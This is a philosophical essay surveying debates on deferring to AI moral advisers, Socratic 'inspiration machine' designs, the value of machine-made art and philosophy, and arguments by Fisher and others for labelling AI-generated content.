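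Critics reply that moral decisions also affect other people, who need those decisions to be right. David Enoch argues that if you know someone is a better judge of a moral question than you are, refusing to defer exposes others to a greater risk of being wronged. If Nadia judges 70 of every 100 such cases correctly and her adviser judges 90, she makes 20 more wrong decisions in every 100 by relying on her own judgment. Her colleagues could fairly object to bearing that extra risk for the sake of her moral education. And if she asks for advice because she badly wants to treat people properly, that motive seems admirable, even if she can't explain the answer.

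Enoch's argument seems right for a single urgent decision, and Hills's seems right about someone who defers all her life. Neither explains how Nadia could know that her adviser is right 90 times in 100, since no test like a biopsy can settle a moral question. In Enoch's example, a man has supported each of his country's wars at first and regretted it later, while a friend opposed them from the beginning. The man's later judgments give him a sort of track record for the friend. Nadia could similarly write down an AI's moral advice and review it later, when she is calm, though she would only learn whether it agrees with her judgment then.

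She can also defer to an AI on only the factual part of the question, such as whether the colleague would lose his job, and still decide for herself what she ought to do. An AI may have a good record on factual matters of that kind.

### Advisers that ask questions

Landes and colleagues propose designing AI advisers to avoid the problem. They contrast "authority machines", which tell users what to do, with "inspiration machines", which help users think. An authority machine might tell someone to order the vegan pizza instead of the steak. An inspiration machine might ask why she would choose one over the other, or explain a moral principle that fits what she has just said. They favour an inspiration machine in the form of a "Socratic" adviser, which Lara and Deckers had proposed earlier.

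They reject two other designs. One would leave moral decisions entirely to a machine that reasons better than people do. The other would give advice based on values the user enters beforehand. They argue that neither would leave people morally better if the machine stopped working. The second also has the fault that it never leads the user to question her own values.

Their argument assumes that a moral adviser should improve people's motives. They grant that people might do more good overall by following authoritative advice based on principles they had chosen themselves. Someone deciding tonight whether to report a safety fault may reasonably want to make the best decision now and work on their motives later.

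An inspiration machine doesn't remove deference either. Landes and colleagues recognise that users will take its questions seriously only if they think it has some standing. Their example is a biologist who ignores a colleague's running joke that her statistics are wrong, but rechecks them when a trained statistician raises the same doubt. The system can also steer a user through the questions it leaves out, and she may not notice if she thinks she reached the conclusion herself. She could prompt it to argue against her conclusion, which would at least show her some of what it had left out.

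### Two identical canvases

In a post on Crooked Timber, Schliesser suspects that professional mathematics will turn into "idiosyncratic virtuosity" and become more like modern art. If so, people would value a proof partly for who made it and how. In *Synthetic Disenchantment*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Julia Minarik argues that it is sensible to value creative work this way, and that by this standard a machine's work is currently worth less than a person's.

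Minarik imagines two red canvases that look exactly alike, one by a human and one by an image generator. She argues that an object's history can affect its value. For example, a counterfeit banknote is worthless however good it looks. Calling a work creative also describes its history. It means that the maker explored, chose a direction without merely following instructions or acting at random, and had some insight into where it might lead. Viewers appreciate a work by reconstructing those choices, which is why someone who can't play chess can't tell a brilliant move from an ordinary one.

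She then gives two reasons for valuing the machine's choices less. The first is that people can't easily reconstruct or imitate them. An image generator makes a picture by removing noise from random dots, which no painter can do, and it can't decide to cut up a photograph and try something else. Her second, deeper reason is that making things is a shared project in which people show one another what they have found worthwhile. A machine can't take part because it takes no pleasure in what it makes.

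The argument about imitation is weaker than it looks. Minarik thinks her conclusion could also apply to theories and proofs, but people can follow a proof regardless of how a machine found it. They can also learn from how a machine plays a game. Landes and colleagues cite research in which professional Go players improved after watching AI programs play. Even when an AI generates pictures, a person may have it make 400 and keep one. Minarik quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré's view that an inventor's true work is choosing among combinations and discarding the useless ones. By that standard, the person who chose the picture did some of the creating.

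These examples don't undermine her other argument, because it doesn't depend on how good the machine is. A child's drawing matters to his father because the child made it for him, and a better drawing from a machine would not replace it. But if the labels on the two red canvases turned out to have been swapped, all of this value would move to the other canvas, whereas a proof would be just as valid under another author's name. Minarik accepts that a medical breakthrough by an AI is as valuable as any other.

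A machine-made work can therefore be true, be useful, or be made in a way that expresses something, and it can have any of these qualities without the others. Only its truth bears directly on whether to believe it. Usefulness affects how much is at stake, and so whether to act on an answer or check it first, but a useful theory can be false, as Ptolemy's was. What the making expresses usually has no bearing on belief, except when a work reports its maker's own life. If a book of advice on grief opens with "when my daughter died", readers give weight to the advice because they think the author lost a daughter. If a machine wrote the sentence, they no longer have that reason, though the advice may still be good.

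### Philosophy written by machines

Philosophy is a harder case, because readers want it to be true but have no agreed test of whether it is. Krzanowski (2024), in *Can we have synthetic philosophy?*, counts a text as machine-made philosophy if a computer wrote it in response to a human's prompt and it meets a chosen standard, such as approval by a panel of experts. A text that a person then corrected or rearranged would not qualify.

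He doubts that such texts will answer philosophy's deep questions. He argues that computers can only recombine digitised sources by statistical rules. Philosophers have not resolved their fundamental questions, so those sources don't contain the answers and computers can't produce them.

The same argument would have shown that no AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, since the sources contained no proof of that. But new combinations of old ideas can settle old questions. The mathematician Jonathan Keating said OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis used many things people had toyed with but never put together. Krzanowski makes a stronger point when he says that philosophers also draw on experience nobody has written down. Descartes began from his own certainty that he was thinking, and a machine that printed his words might not be reporting anything.

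Readers of philosophy seldom need to defer to the author. They can follow an argument that free will is an illusion, look for a false premise and make up their own minds, no matter who wrote it. If an AI said that free will is an illusion without giving an argument, the statement would be nearly worthless, even if it were true, because people ask the question in order to understand the answer.

### Labels

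To take a work's origin into account, people have to know what it is. Fisher, in *Something AI Should Tell You*, argues that social media platforms should make users label synthetic content, meaning text, pictures, sound or video from generative AI. She gives three reasons that concern truth:

- Much of it is inaccurate. People often use these tools precisely to show things that never happened.
- It is convincing when it is inaccurate. A drawing may be wrong but doesn't look like a record of events, whereas a synthetic picture can look just like a photograph.
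- Its errors are unlike human ones. People can often guess why a speaker might lie, but that won't help them spot a citation that a language model has invented.

In principle, Fisher's argument from accuracy covers only content that someone could reasonably believe. So a picture of a lettuce with the face of Liz Truss, the former British prime minister, needs no label, but a picture of Truss in a lettuce costume does. Fisher suspects that platforms couldn't draw this distinction in practice and would do better to label everything. She also argues that people have an interest in recognising what other people express, even when the content is accurate. For example, someone who receives a letter of condolence from a friend may want to know whether the friend wrote it.

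Labels would also help people trust accurate content. Suppose a platform has 80 photographs, of which 95 per cent are accurate, and 20 realistic synthetic pictures, of which 10 per cent are accurate. Without labels, a viewer should be 78 per cent confident in each picture. If every synthetic picture is labelled, she can be 95 per cent confident in the photographs and mostly ignore the rest. But if only half of the synthetic pictures are labelled, about 86 per cent of all unlabelled pictures will be accurate, and a viewer who assumes they are all photographs will trust them too much.

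Readers learn less about accuracy from labels on text. Fisher concedes that the accuracy argument for labels is weaker there, because developers have reasons to make their models' answers true, and it has grown weaker as models have improved. The label "Written by AI" applies to both an unreliable chatbot and a system with an excellent record. A reader deciding whether to believe a medical answer would learn more from a label that gave the model's name and version, because she could then look up how often that model is right.
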